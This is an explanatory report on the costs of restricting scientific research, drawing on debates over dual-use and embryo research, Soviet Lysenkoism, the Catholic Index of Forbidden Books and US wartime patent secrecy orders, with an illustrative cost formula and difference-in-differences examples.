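# The Costs of Forbidding Science: Evidence on Research Restrictions and Their Side Effects

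## The argument and how it can be tested

Governments, research funders, journals and scientists themselves sometimes limit what research can be done or published. Some limits are meant to prevent danger, as with dual-use research, such as an experiment on a virus that can help both a vaccine maker and a weapons programme. Others reflect moral objections. Some people oppose research that destroys human embryos, for example, however useful the results. Opponents of such limits often reply that forbidding research also does harm, sometimes more than the research would have done. People have long made this argument in disputes over genetics, cloning and pathogens, and they now make it about publishing research on what AI systems can do.

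A restriction here means any rule or agreement that limits which research people do, who may do it, who pays for it or what they may publish. Most regulation of science falls outside this definition. Laboratory safety codes and rules on human subjects, for example, govern where and how researchers work but seldom forbid them to study a question. American policy has long favoured keeping restrictions to a minimum. In a 1985 directive, President Reagan stated that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

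### Five kinds of restriction

A ban makes research unlawful, as Germany did in 1990 with all genetic research on human embryos. A funding limit is formally milder. It withholds public money but leaves the research lawful, so a company, a charity or another government can still pay for it.

Rules on materials instead govern who may hold a pathogen, a toxin or a chemical. *The dual use of research ethics committees* explains that the US Patriot Act and Bioterrorism Act control access to dangerous materials, their transfer and their storage. A laboratory that follows these rules may study any question it likes.

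A moratorium is a temporary halt, which a legislature, a funder or scientists themselves may call. People can favour one without thinking the research is wrong. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government on cloning, distinguished between judging research to be wrong and wanting to restrict it. For example, someone may see nothing wrong in cloning for biomedical research and still want a moratorium on practical grounds. Someone may also condemn cloning to produce children but oppose a law against it, because they are reluctant to give the police more power over reproduction.

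Last, a limit on publication allows the experiment but restricts how it is reported. In 2007, a draft from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the United States government, set out degrees of restriction: adding context to the paper, deleting the sensitive parts, delaying publication, sending the paper only to qualified readers, or publishing nothing.

### Three claimed costs

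Opponents of restrictions say that these delay defensive work, meaning research that finds, prevents or repairs the very harm at issue, because attack and defence rely on some of the same knowledge. A laboratory that wants a vaccine against an altered virus needs to know which alterations matter, and it may learn this only from experiments that a cautious regulator would stop first. Attackers, meanwhile, ignore the rule. *The Problems with Forbidding Science* (2009), by Gary Marchant, who directed a centre for law and science at Arizona State University, and his colleague Lynda Pope, argues that biotechnology may offer the best protection against both the weapons it makes possible and natural outbreaks such as avian flu or SARS. However, a restriction weakens defence in this way only where defenders would have used the result before attackers could exploit it.

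The second claimed cost is displacement, in which restricted work continues in another country, under another funder or in secret. A scientific result holds wherever someone obtains it, so moving the research abroad does little to reduce a danger that comes from the knowledge itself. Marchant and Pope point to prominent stem cell researchers who had already moved to friendlier jurisdictions. Displacement at least weakens the restriction, and it makes the work more dangerous if the new setting has weaker safety rules or no outside scrutiny.

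The remaining claim is that even a short halt to research could reduce scientific capacity long after the halt ends. Scientific capacity means the trained people, institutions, materials and published knowledge on which later research depends. A laboratory without a grant lets its staff go, students choose another field, collections are no longer maintained, and papers that others would have built on are never published. Nobody can reverse all these losses as soon as the restriction ends. Evidence is needed to establish how long recovery takes, and it may be fairly quick if research continued in other countries, because the field can import people and results.

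"Bans on science" is too broad a category for the evidence because the side effects differ by type of restriction. A funding limit is likely to displace research into privately funded work, which remains legal. A publication limit preserves capacity in the laboratory that did the work but withholds it from everyone else, including people who build defences. Rules on materials mostly affect laboratories that would have entered the field but decide that the paperwork is not worth it, and these laboratories are hard to identify afterwards.

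### Marchant and Pope's objections to law

Marchant and Pope wrote for a special issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics* that grew out of a 2006 conference on pathogen research, nanotechnology and human enhancement, according to the ASU News article *LST faculty published in journal*. They see five problems with using statutes and regulations to prohibit kinds of research, though they do not argue that science should have no limits.

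Legal definitions are imprecise because a statute has to fix its terms while the field keeps changing, and few legislators have the training to draft those terms well. Bills in five American states defined human cloning in words that appeared to outlaw identical twins but did not cover the laboratory technique the sponsors wanted to stop.

Enforcement is difficult because research is international. Every government on record at the United Nations favoured a declaration against reproductive cloning. An attempt at a worldwide ban still failed because governments could not agree on whether to include therapeutic cloning, which makes embryos for research and treatment rather than to produce a child.

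The results of a line of research are also hard to foresee. Few people in the 1960s would have guessed that studying certain bacterial enzymes would let biologists cut and splice DNA at chosen places, a technique that became central to biotechnology. A legislature that had banned that research would not have known it was giving up the technique.

Laws also stay in force after the science behind them changes. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Later tests suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause such cancers at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts blocked them, and Congress did not update the statute until 1996.

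The fifth problem is that outside interests influence legislators and regulators. Some members of Congress publicly attacked a series of grants for research on human sexuality, all of which had passed peer review at the National Institutes of Health. The list of studies they attacked came from the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative advocacy group.

These examples are uneven evidence. The definition that covered identical twins comes from proposed bills, the Delaney Clause regulated food rather than research, and the sexuality grants show political pressure on science rather than legal prohibition. Marchant and Pope establish that such laws can go wrong in several ways, but they do not count the laws that worked or measure what any restriction cost. They conclude only that legal prohibition should be reserved for extreme cases with severe and unavoidable risks, and that even then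 it should be as narrow as possible.

For the rest, they recommend norms, codes of conduct, voluntary standards and restrictions on publication. Researchers might, for instance, report what they learned from a pathogen's genome without publishing the full sequence. They see two advantages in voluntary codes: scientists can amend them faster than a parliament can amend a statute, and a damaged reputation follows a scientist abroad, where a national law does not apply. The article therefore argues for some restrictions over others and can't be used as an argument against restriction in general, though its title suggests that reading.

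Others dispute the recommended substitutes. Kraemer and Gostin (2012), in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, argue that a transparent review process inside institutions would balance scientific freedom and national security better than publication restrictions. *The dual use of research ethics committees* takes an opposing view, stating in its subtitle that professional self-governance "falls short in preserving biosecurity".

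### Kass and the authority of the polity

Leon Kass, a University of Chicago professor who trained as a physician and a biochemist, put the opposing case in the same special issue. His *Forbidding Science: Some Beginning Reflections* (2009) starts from the growing power to manipulate human bodies and minds, which people can use to heal disease but also to satisfy desires, control deviant behaviour or change human nature. Kass therefore thinks that what he calls our humanity is at stake, as well as safety. He argues that citizens in a democracy should oversee such matters through their political institutions, and not leave them solely to self-appointed scientific or ethical experts.

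Kass had held this view for decades. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates on the new biology, he called for political control of research in a 1971 article and attacked those who resisted it as "proponents of laissez-faire". In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued for a ban on cloning humans, and three years later he testified to a House subcommittee in support of a bill to impose one. The House passed such bills in 2001 and 2003, but neither passed the Senate.

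Part of the case against leaving oversight to experts is historical. The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public* retells an argument by John H. Evans about the national bioethics commissions that began in the mid-1970s. These commissions came to take the goals of research mostly for granted and to debate only the means. Evans held that the change was deliberate, and that it protected research from public oversight by moving responsibility from elected legislatures to advisory bodies of working bioethicists. If he is right about the motive, voluntary codes look less neutral as an alternative to law, because they leave the decision to the people with the most to lose from strict rules. *Toward a better bioethics* (2009), a commentary on Kass's article, accepts the complaint but does not call for legislatures to take over. It proposes that bioethicists work in partnership with scientists instead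 of proselytizing or prohibiting.

Kass is closer to Marchant and Pope than he first appears. He calls governing dangerous knowledge a daunting task and sees little evidence "that we have the will or the wisdom to do it well". Marchant and Pope accept that some research might warrant prohibition. The main question is whether a legislature's poor performance counts against its authority. A legislature can have the right to decide and still decide badly, and evidence about costs can improve its decisions without settling whether it should make them.

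### The separate claim of a right to inquire

Some opponents of restrictions appeal to a right to free inquiry, a claim that the philosopher Stephen Stich examined during the recombinant DNA dispute of the 1970s. The same people often argue from the costs of restrictions as well, so the two arguments are easy to confuse. But someone who believes in the right can oppose a ban even if it has no costs and prevents some harm, while someone who argues only from costs has to withdraw the objection if the costs prove small.

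The legal standing of such a right varies. Germany's constitution declares research free, and in 2004 California voters approved a law that establishes "a right to conduct stem cell research". The question is open in the United States as a whole because the Supreme Court has never squarely addressed it, according to Weinstein (2009) in *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*.

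The philosophical grounds also vary, and Wilholt (2006) considers them separately in *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research*. The argument from autonomy holds that people need knowledge to live self-determined lives, so nobody should obstruct their search for it. This protects researchers from interference but does not entitle them to public money, so it does not rule out funding limits. The argument from democracy holds that citizens cannot judge policy without knowledge from sources independent of government. Wilholt finds this argument strong but narrow, since it covers climate research and toxicology but gives little support to mapping the stars.

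Wilholt's remaining ground is a different kind of argument, from social epistemology. Nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed, so a community whose members choose their own projects should discover more, and sooner, than one that follows a central plan. John Stuart Mill's defence of unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859) also rests on human fallibility. But Wilholt's argument is a prediction about results, so it depends on evidence just as the argument from costs does, and it doesn't protect research that a society could stop without loss.

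*The dual use of research ethics committees* notes that even when freedom of research is treated as a good in itself, the need to prevent mass casualties can outweigh it. Historical cases can show what harm restrictions do, but not whether people have a right to inquire.

### A ledger for the costs

The argument from costs is easier to check with its parts in one line. The formula is this report's own illustration and does not come from the literature:

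net benefit = H(1 − s·r) − (B + D + K)

H is the expected harm without the restriction, s is the share of the work that continues through displacement, and r is the risk of the displaced work relative to the original, where 1 means equal risk. B is lost benefits, D is lost defensive work, and K is lost scientific capacity. All quantities except s and r must be measured in the same unit, which is rarely possible in real cases.

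Take H = 100 and s = 0.4, so that two fifths of the work continues somewhere else.

| r | s·r | Harm that remains | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 120 | −20 |

If the displaced work is no riskier than before, the restriction averts 60 units of harm and is worthwhile if B, D and K total less than 60. If the displaced work is twice as risky, the restriction averts only 20 units, and ordinary values of B, D and K could outweigh that. Once s·r exceeds 1 (here, when r is above 2.5), the restriction increases the harm it is meant to reduce, so it fails even if B, D and K are all zero.

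Because s cannot be larger than 1, displacement produces this result only if the displaced work is more dangerous than the work it replaces. If laboratories moved abroad, the restriction achieved less than its supporters hoped, but a critic still has to show that conditions there were worse. A move from one well-run laboratory to another leaves r near 1, while secret work with no outside inspection might push it much higher.

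The terms also depend on one another. Displaced work still produces benefits, so the world's lost benefits should shrink as s grows. Marchant and Pope warn both that forbidden research will move elsewhere and that society will miss discoveries. Both warnings can be partly true, but the same piece of work cannot both continue in full elsewhere and be entirely lost to society. Even if all the work moves, the country that imposed the rule still loses, because its own people and institutions have gone. Any estimate of loss therefore has to specify whose loss it is.

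H is the hardest term to estimate. For dual-use research, it is a small probability multiplied by a very large harm, and a restriction that prevented a disaster is hard to distinguish from one that prevented nothing. Objections like Kass's fit even less well, because there is no obvious way to quantify damage to our humanity.

### Estimating the loss

Suppose a government restricts one field of biology and leaves a similar field alone. The figures below are invented.

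| Papers per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Comparison field | 100 | 140 | +40 |

A method called difference-in-differences compares the two changes: 10 − 40 = −30. By this estimate, the restricted field would have produced 140 papers without the rule, 30 more than it did. Because the field still grew, looking at it alone could suggest that the rule did no damage. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used this method to study the American funding limit on embryonic stem cells.

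The method assumes that the two fields would have grown alike without the restriction. Analysts usually check whether they did so in earlier years, which supports the assumption without proving it. The method also assumes that the restriction didn't affect the comparison field, which is doubtful because displaced scientists may move into it. If ten of the comparison field's 140 papers came from scientists who left the restricted field, it would have published 130 without them. The restricted field would presumably also have published 130 had there been no restriction, so it lost 20 papers. Science as a whole lost only ten, because the other ten were published in the comparison field. The method would still give a loss of 30. The same error can affect any comparison between a country with a restriction and the countries to which its scientists emigrated.

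Fear can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *The Chilling Effect*, a study of how researchers react to controversy, describes a worry among scientists and journalists that political attacks on some studies deter a much wider range of research. If scientists in the comparison field also become cautious, that field grows more slowly, and the restriction appears to have done less harm than it did.

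Even with better comparisons, the things analysts count would still be weak measures. Papers are plentiful and easy to date, but a limit on publication reduces their number even if the research continues, and secret work produces none. The number of papers also might hardly change when the published ones no longer give a fair picture. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* warns that if scientists discourage certain findings regardless of whether they are valid, the literature can point overwhelmingly to a conclusion that is more often false.

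Patents record inventions that someone thought worth protecting, but basic science often yields no patents, and a firm may prefer to keep a method secret. Citations are the usual way to trace follow-on research, meaning later work that builds on a result, but scientists also cite papers to refute them, and citations take years to build up. All of these counts measure loss by volume. If Marchant and Pope are right about unforeseen discoveries, most of the value may lie in a few results that nobody could have identified beforehand. A field could then lose a tenth of its papers without losing any of those results, or lose a single paper that mattered more than all the rest. Paper counts also don't show whether defensive work produced a vaccine or a repair in time, which is what matters for such work.

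## Soviet genetics and the Catholic Index of Forbidden Books

Paper counts are weak measures, but the effect of banning a whole theory for decades should be visible even in them. The two best-known bans of this kind had doctrinal motives. The Soviet Communist Party outlawed genetics in 1948. The Catholic Church issued its first long list of prohibited books, the Index, in 1559 and the last version in 1948.

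### How Soviet geneticists lost their institutions

Soviet geneticists had an international reputation in the 1920s, and the state funded them generously. The plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov gathered seeds in about 50 countries for breeding. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov's network had 400 research stations and about 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

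Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, rose to prominence during a farming crisis. Forced collectivization had brought hunger by the end of the decade, and the government wanted quick results. Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years, faster than the four or five that geneticists promised. He promoted vernalization, the chilling of winter crop seeds so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that the treatment raised yields and that plants passed its effects on to their offspring. The second claim contradicted genetics and revived the Lamarckian idea that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

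*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that several experts called vernalization promising in 1929 but asked for thorough tests first. The government ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because it reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

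Much of the violence came before the ban. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the head of government about Vavilov's "anti-Soviet" remarks, and the authorities arrested Vavilov the next year. He received a death sentence, later commuted to 20 years in prison, according to Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*. He starved to death in prison in early 1943. At least ten leading researchers from his plant institute were shot or died in prison, twelve others survived long terms in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs.

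By 1941 Lysenko's followers controlled almost all the genetics research institutions, but Krementsov (1996) notes that geneticists kept their university posts and a few laboratories. Schools still taught genetics, and biologists still criticised Lysenko openly.

That ended with a session of the agricultural academy from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech beforehand. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. After Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, three of the eight recanted at once and four more did so later. Joseph Rapoport, who studied chemicals that cause mutations, did not recant and could not return to science for ten years.

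Later that month the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine and to rebuild their courses around it. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, and laboratories lost their mutant strains. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy of Sciences commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in autumn 1948, 66 of them professors. He put the total at several thousand, including people who were demoted or lost only a leadership post. The Academy of Sciences lost fewer staff than the universities. Its president, Nikolai's brother, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, publicly endorsed Lysenko and in return was allowed to have the Academy conduct its own purge.

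### Shelter under the physicists

Party ideologists also planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because the country needed nuclear research. That need protected some geneticists too. Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky had worked in Germany, and Soviet forces imprisoned him after the war. *Nikolai V. Timofeeff-Ressovsky*, a biography from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, explains that his knowledge of radiation biology let him continue studying genetics in a military laboratory.

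In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, asked the Party leadership to end Lysenko's dominance. Genetics laboratories opened inside the Academy's physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, and the Academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, a history of that institute, stresses that scientists with ties to defence projects could point to the rapid progress of molecular research.

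Other work continued under a false description. At the 1948 session, the breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko credited Lysenko's biology for a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat that he had bred by genetic methods. This is displacement within a single country, so the official record overstates how much research stopped.

Lysenko lost his protection when the Party removed Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, in October 1964. Gordin (2018), in *Lysenko unemployed*, dates the ban from 1948 to 1965, about 17 years. The publisher's description of Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* gives thirty years, which would put the start at Lysenko's rise in the 1930s. The count could also be shorter, since Leningrad State University resumed lectures on genetics in 1955, seven years after the session, and the first new genetics textbook appeared in 1963.

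The recovery cannot be dated to a single year either. Gordin rejects the usual story of a rise and fall and emphasises that institutions have to be dismantled as well as theories. The official who had chaired the 1948 session was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and Lysenko's followers kept training students.

### Famine, terror and the damage to biology

The dates of the Soviet famines do not fit well with popular accounts, which often blame Lysenko for mass starvation. The blog post *Stalin decided what was good science millions starved* (2026), for example, claims that millions died as a result of Stalin's support for him. The famine of 1932–1933 killed about six million people, but it came some fifteen years before the ban on genetics and soon after the order to adopt vernalization. Collectivization, grain seizures and drought had already damaged farming. Another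 famine killed about two million people after the war, but it too came before the August session. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, hunger helped Lysenko rise, because officials wanted quick harvests and Stalin wanted someone to blame.

Lysenko's methods could still have reduced the food supply. The government imposed a technique that sometimes reduced germination, and extended it rapidly to more land. But that harm would have come from forcing farmers to use an untested method, not from forbidding research. To estimate the harm from the ban itself, an analyst would need to know how much better Soviet crops would have been if breeders had used genetics freely, and separate this from the effects of war damage, weather and collective farming. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that the break with genetics hurt the food supply, but they do not estimate the loss. Luk'ianenko's wheat suggests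 that practical breeding suffered less than theory did.

The evidence of harm to biology is better because other sciences provide a comparison. Terror, war and central planning affected them all, yet *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) finds no general decline in Soviet science and remarkable advances in some areas. It acknowledges that the campaign against genetics damaged biology and agricultural science. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) describes a similar contrast between mathematics, which thrived despite its isolation, and economics, which nearly disappeared after the repressions of the 1930s. If dictatorship alone explained the damage to biology, mathematics should have declined too. This reasoning resembles difference-in-differences, though without numbers.

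The comparison is imperfect because physics had military patrons and the terror hit some fields harder than others. It also cannot separate the effects of a ban from those of the violence behind it, since genetics lost Vavilov and many of his colleagues years before 1948. The ban's own effect is clearest in training. Students learned Lysenko's doctrine during the years when biologists abroad discovered the double helix and founded molecular biology, and some of those students later taught others.

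The damage also spread beyond genetics. In 1950 Soviet academies held sessions on physiology, cytology and microbiology, which condemned major achievements and praised Olga Lepeshinskaia's claim to have seen cells emerge from unstructured matter. Soyfer (2001) adds soil science, statistics and cybernetics to the fields that collapsed, and blames the Party's intervention more than Lysenko. On that view, the ban on genetics was one result of the Party's wider power to settle scientific questions by decree, and the harm it did can't be measured separately.

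Comparing what happened to genetics in different Eastern European countries might provide a cleaner test, because their political systems were roughly the same but their acceptance of Lysenko's doctrine varied. East German biologists gave it almost no support, Hungarians were criticising it by 1953, and it survived in Romania until the mid-1960s. Borinskaya and colleagues describe this variation but do not measure its effects.

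### The Index and Italian scholarship

The Index involved less violence than the Soviet suppression of genetics and left better data. The Council of Trent revised Pope Paul IV's original list in 1564. The Church condemned everything by some authors and particular works by others. Readers who kept forbidden books risked excommunication and the loss of their property.

Some authors, such as Giordano Bruno and Galileo, suffered severely, but a listing did not always put the author in danger. The Church listed the poet John Barclay in 1608, yet he moved to Rome in 1616 at the Pope's invitation. Because control over books was partly separate from persecution of their authors, the effects of that control are easier to study.

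In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) collected records of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They checked each name against the Index and counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in today's library catalogues.

| Period | Published scholars, Italy | Share censored | Median publications, Italy | Median publications, all Europe |
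|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–69 | 210 | 7% | 72 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 401 | 11% | 93 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 773 | 8% | 73 | 61 |
| 1610–79 | 778 | 7% | 40 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 782 | 5% | 27 | 51 |

Some scholars in the first two rows count as censored because the Church also banned older books. The median censored author had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar in the second period, and about six times as many by the last. The most able people may have moved to safer subjects, as the Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci may have done when he gave up mathematics for canon law. Or the Church may have changed its targets. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

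Blasutto and de la Croix therefore built a model. Each generation reads a limited number of books, some compliant with Church doctrine and some "revolutionary". Authors keep the best idea of each kind that they meet, combine it with a new one and write again. Printers then choose which kind to produce, depending on quality and price. Censorship removes a fraction β of the revolutionary books that people would otherwise have read. If m is the revolutionary share of printing in one generation, the share in the next is:

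m′ = (1 − β)m² / [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²]

Because m is squared, the revolutionary share grows towards 100% if it is above a threshold of 1/(2 − β) and shrinks towards zero if it is below. The threshold is 50% without censorship, and the estimated β of 18% raises the threshold to about 55%. The estimated revolutionary share in 1470–1539 was 52%, between the two thresholds, so fairly mild censorship was enough to reverse the trend. In the simulations, the share falls to 29% by 1680–1749 with censorship and rises to 62% without it.

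The main result is that average log publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 43% higher without censorship. The implied increase in publications is far larger than 43%, because the averages are natural logarithms. They are 3.40 with censorship and 4.88 without, which correspond to roughly 30 and 130 publications for a typical scholar. About half of the implied loss comes from talent moving into compliant work and the rest from books that later scholars could not read.

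Blasutto and de la Croix also tested a rival explanation, Italy's economic decline. If income per head had stayed at its early level, log publications would have been 12% higher, about a quarter of the effect of censorship. Wars, plagues and shorter lives also explain little, because longevity and urban population had recovered by the last period while scholarly output remained low.

In the data, Italy's average log output fell from 113% of Britain's in 1470–1539 to 73% in 1680–1749. In the model, it would have ended at 105% without censorship. Censorship therefore accounts for all of Italy's fall behind Britain in the model, though Italy would still have lost most of its early lead without it. Blasutto and de la Croix conclude more cautiously that censorship was one of the main drivers of the decline.

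That caution is sensible. The estimate ranged from 27% to 59% when they varied the samples, the measures and the form of censorship, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. But every version assumes that ideas compound in roughly this way, and the starting share of 52% is close to the point where revolutionary work would have faded even without a censor. The counts also mix science with law and poetry and depend on which books libraries kept.

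Blasutto and de la Croix cite two other studies that support the direction of the effect by different methods. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) looked at the number of books printed, and Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021) looked at publishing firms in Venice. Both reportedly found that censorship reduced publication.

Much of the loss was confined to Italy, because the Church struggled to enforce its lists abroad and scholars elsewhere carried on with the forbidden subjects. The historian Amir Alexander has argued that there would have been no calculus if the Jesuits had succeeded in suppressing infinitesimals, the indefinitely small quantities on which early calculus relied. Judith Grabiner, reviewing his book, replied that seventeenth-century mathematics already had too much momentum for philosophical objections to stop it. Control was incomplete even inside Italy. In *Expurgated Books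 as an Archive of Practice*, Marcus studies copies in which censors crossed out passages. The crossings-out could draw a reader's eye to the words they were meant to hide.

### From false doctrine to real danger

Neither ban averted a physical danger, so H, the expected harm in the earlier formula, is close to zero, and almost any damage the ban did makes it a failure. A ban on a dangerous experiment could do just as much damage and still be worthwhile. These cases can therefore only help estimate the damage such a ban would do, not show whether it is justified.

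Even the harm these bans caused is an imperfect guide to the harm a safety ban would cause. A safety ban normally assumes that the science is correct, since few people fear an experiment that would not work. Much of the Soviet damage came from requiring people to teach a false theory, which a safety ban does not do. A safety ban is also usually narrower, so a scientist who may not perform one experiment can often do related work in the same field. Bans on embryo research in some countries fall between the two types, because their supporters reject a method on moral grounds but do not dispute the biology.

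It can be hard to tell whether a theory is being restricted for doctrinal reasons or because it is dangerous, since people who want to suppress it may call it dangerous. Lysenko told Stalin in 1947 that Western genetics served eugenics and racism. Such claims were hard to correct because critics could not safely contest them after 1948. Mistaken claims of danger are easier to correct under a safety restriction that leaves people free to dispute the risk and publish evidence against it.

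The movement of talent is the finding most likely to apply to other research restrictions. Young researchers have reason to avoid any field where a regulator may stop their work, even if enforcement is light. The strength of this effect should depend on how much of the field the rule covers, which in the Italian model was about half of all books.

Recovery is harder to judge from these cases because the forbidden research continued abroad in both. Soviet physicists could point to foreign molecular biology when they argued for genetics, and Soviet biologists could rejoin a field that was still active elsewhere. Supporters of a safety ban usually want it to hold everywhere. If it did, research could not move abroad, but a country that later lifted the ban would have no foreign laboratories to learn from.

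## Secret patents in the Second World War

Unlike the bans on genetics and on books, patent secrecy in the United States guarded against a physical danger, because an enemy could copy any weapon or material described in a published patent. From July 1940, the patent office ordered the owners of more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret, and it lifted nearly all of these orders together when the war ended. The effects of this secrecy are unusually easy to trace, because patents record dates, owners and references to earlier inventions.

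### How a secrecy order worked

Congress first authorised patent secrecy orders in October 1917, and the power lapsed after the First World War. The law of 1 July 1940 revived it for inventions whose disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". The economist Daniel Gross reconstructed the procedure from government archives in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), which *Management Science* published in 2023.

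Patent examiners sent applications that they thought concerned national defence to a special division. Technical staff from four bodies reviewed them there: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which contracted out most of the government's wartime research. One reviewer asked whether the invention bore directly on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. A single recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four bodies had to agree before the patent office lifted an order. Lifting an order could take six months, and an official admitted to a natural tendency to "play it safe".

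The inventor then received a standard letter that forbade disclosure without permission and offered no appeal. The patent office also stopped examining the application, so the inventor had no patent to enforce. At first the only penalty was the loss of patent rights, but in 1941 Congress added up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It also barred inventors from filing any American invention abroad without consent. As a result, the company National Cash Register risked losing its British rights unless it pursued an application that the American order required it to keep secret.

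Inventors could offer their work to the government and ask for payment later. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, counts 5,078 such offers by March 1945 but only a handful of known claims for compensation, few of which succeeded.

The office issued about one secrecy order for every 25 applications, but the rate was far higher in some fields. In their peak years, secrecy orders covered 61% of radar patents, 62% of those on synthetic resins and rubber, and 71% of those on cryptography.

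On 30 August 1945 the new patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the reviewing agencies. They agreed to end every order on 30 November unless an agency asked for an exception. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

The meeting also discussed a permanent secrecy policy for peacetime. Officials who had run the wartime programme feared that such a policy would drive invention underground, delay the use of new technology and slow progress. They also argued that it would delay defensive work. If civilians could use inventions such as radar, they would find the faults, and the armed forces would have a better product when they needed it.

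### Patent owners who changed fields

Gross identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He also found about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left public. He excluded the atomic bomb project's patents because the government kept them secret after 1945.

Comparing all secret patents with all public ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Without accounting for how officials chose them, that difference would suggest that secrecy helps.

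To measure the effect on firms and other patent owners, Gross therefore compared owners who had received many secrecy orders with those who had received few. Every owner in the main sample had at least one pre-1940 patent and at least one wartime secrecy order. For each field, he calculated the share of an owner's wartime applications that officials had made secret. He then checked whether the owner filed any patent in that field in each five-year period after the war, relative to the early 1930s.

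The table converts his estimates into the change, in percentage points, for every additional 10% of an owner's applications under secrecy.

| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| War research contractors | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Non-contractors | −4.0 | −3.8 | −2.6 |
| Fewer than 20 pre-war patents | −6.7 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| 20 or more pre-war patents | −2.2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

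An owner with half its applications in a field under secrecy was, on average, about 11 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than an owner with a tenth under secrecy. Most of the effect came from owners with the highest rates of secrecy, so an occasional secrecy order probably did little. The estimates for contractors and for large owners are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

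Some owners stopped patenting for a time, most often those whose pre-war patents were all in one field. Large firms could move their research into other fields. Gross suggests that some of them may even have gained, because secrecy held back their competitors and they had other ways to protect their inventions.

Contractors had the government as a customer and could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. At the August meeting, a representative of the Petroleum Administration for War said that strict secrecy would have hampered the oil industry enormously, so the agency had issued general permits to exchange information. Synthetic rubber makers had a similar arrangement. The restriction therefore only partly applied to people doing defensive work, and most of the measured harm fell on people outside the war effort.

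It is less clear whether the affected owners invented less or only patented less. If they switched to trade secrets, the officials were right about inventors hiding their work, but the research may have survived. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, based on indirect evidence: large firms should be the most ready to swap patents for trade secrets, yet they reacted least. Small owners who would later receive many orders were already patenting somewhat less in the late 1930s, before any orders existed. That difference could be chance, but part of the later gap may have had another cause.

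### Fewer inventions that built on the secret ones

Gross's second comparison relies on nearly all the orders ending together. An inventor who applied in 1940 could face five years of secrecy, while one who applied in early 1945 faced only months. Secret patents from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to be granted than others in their class, but there was no measurable difference for those from 1945.

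For each filing year, he compared secret patents with public ones of the same class, then checked how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. This is difference-in-differences again, but it compares long and short secrecy instead of a restricted and an unrestricted field. His main measure was whether any later patent cited the invention. Patent examiners made most of these citations, so a citation shows that the later invention was closely related, but its inventor may not have read the earlier patent.

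Among owners without war contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left public. Secret patents filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, which would be expected if officials picked the better inventions and secrecy ended too soon to hurt them. The difference between long and short secrecy is therefore about 13 points. Of all patents in this period, 86% received at least one citation.

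There was no detectable effect for contractors. The change for all patents together was 3 points, which could be chance, so the finding depends on separating the two groups. The permits to share information are a good reason to separate them, and two further checks support the result. The pattern does not appear in patents that officials reviewed but left public, or in owners' citations to their own earlier patents. The lack of an effect on owners' citations makes sense because an order cannot hide an invention from its owner.

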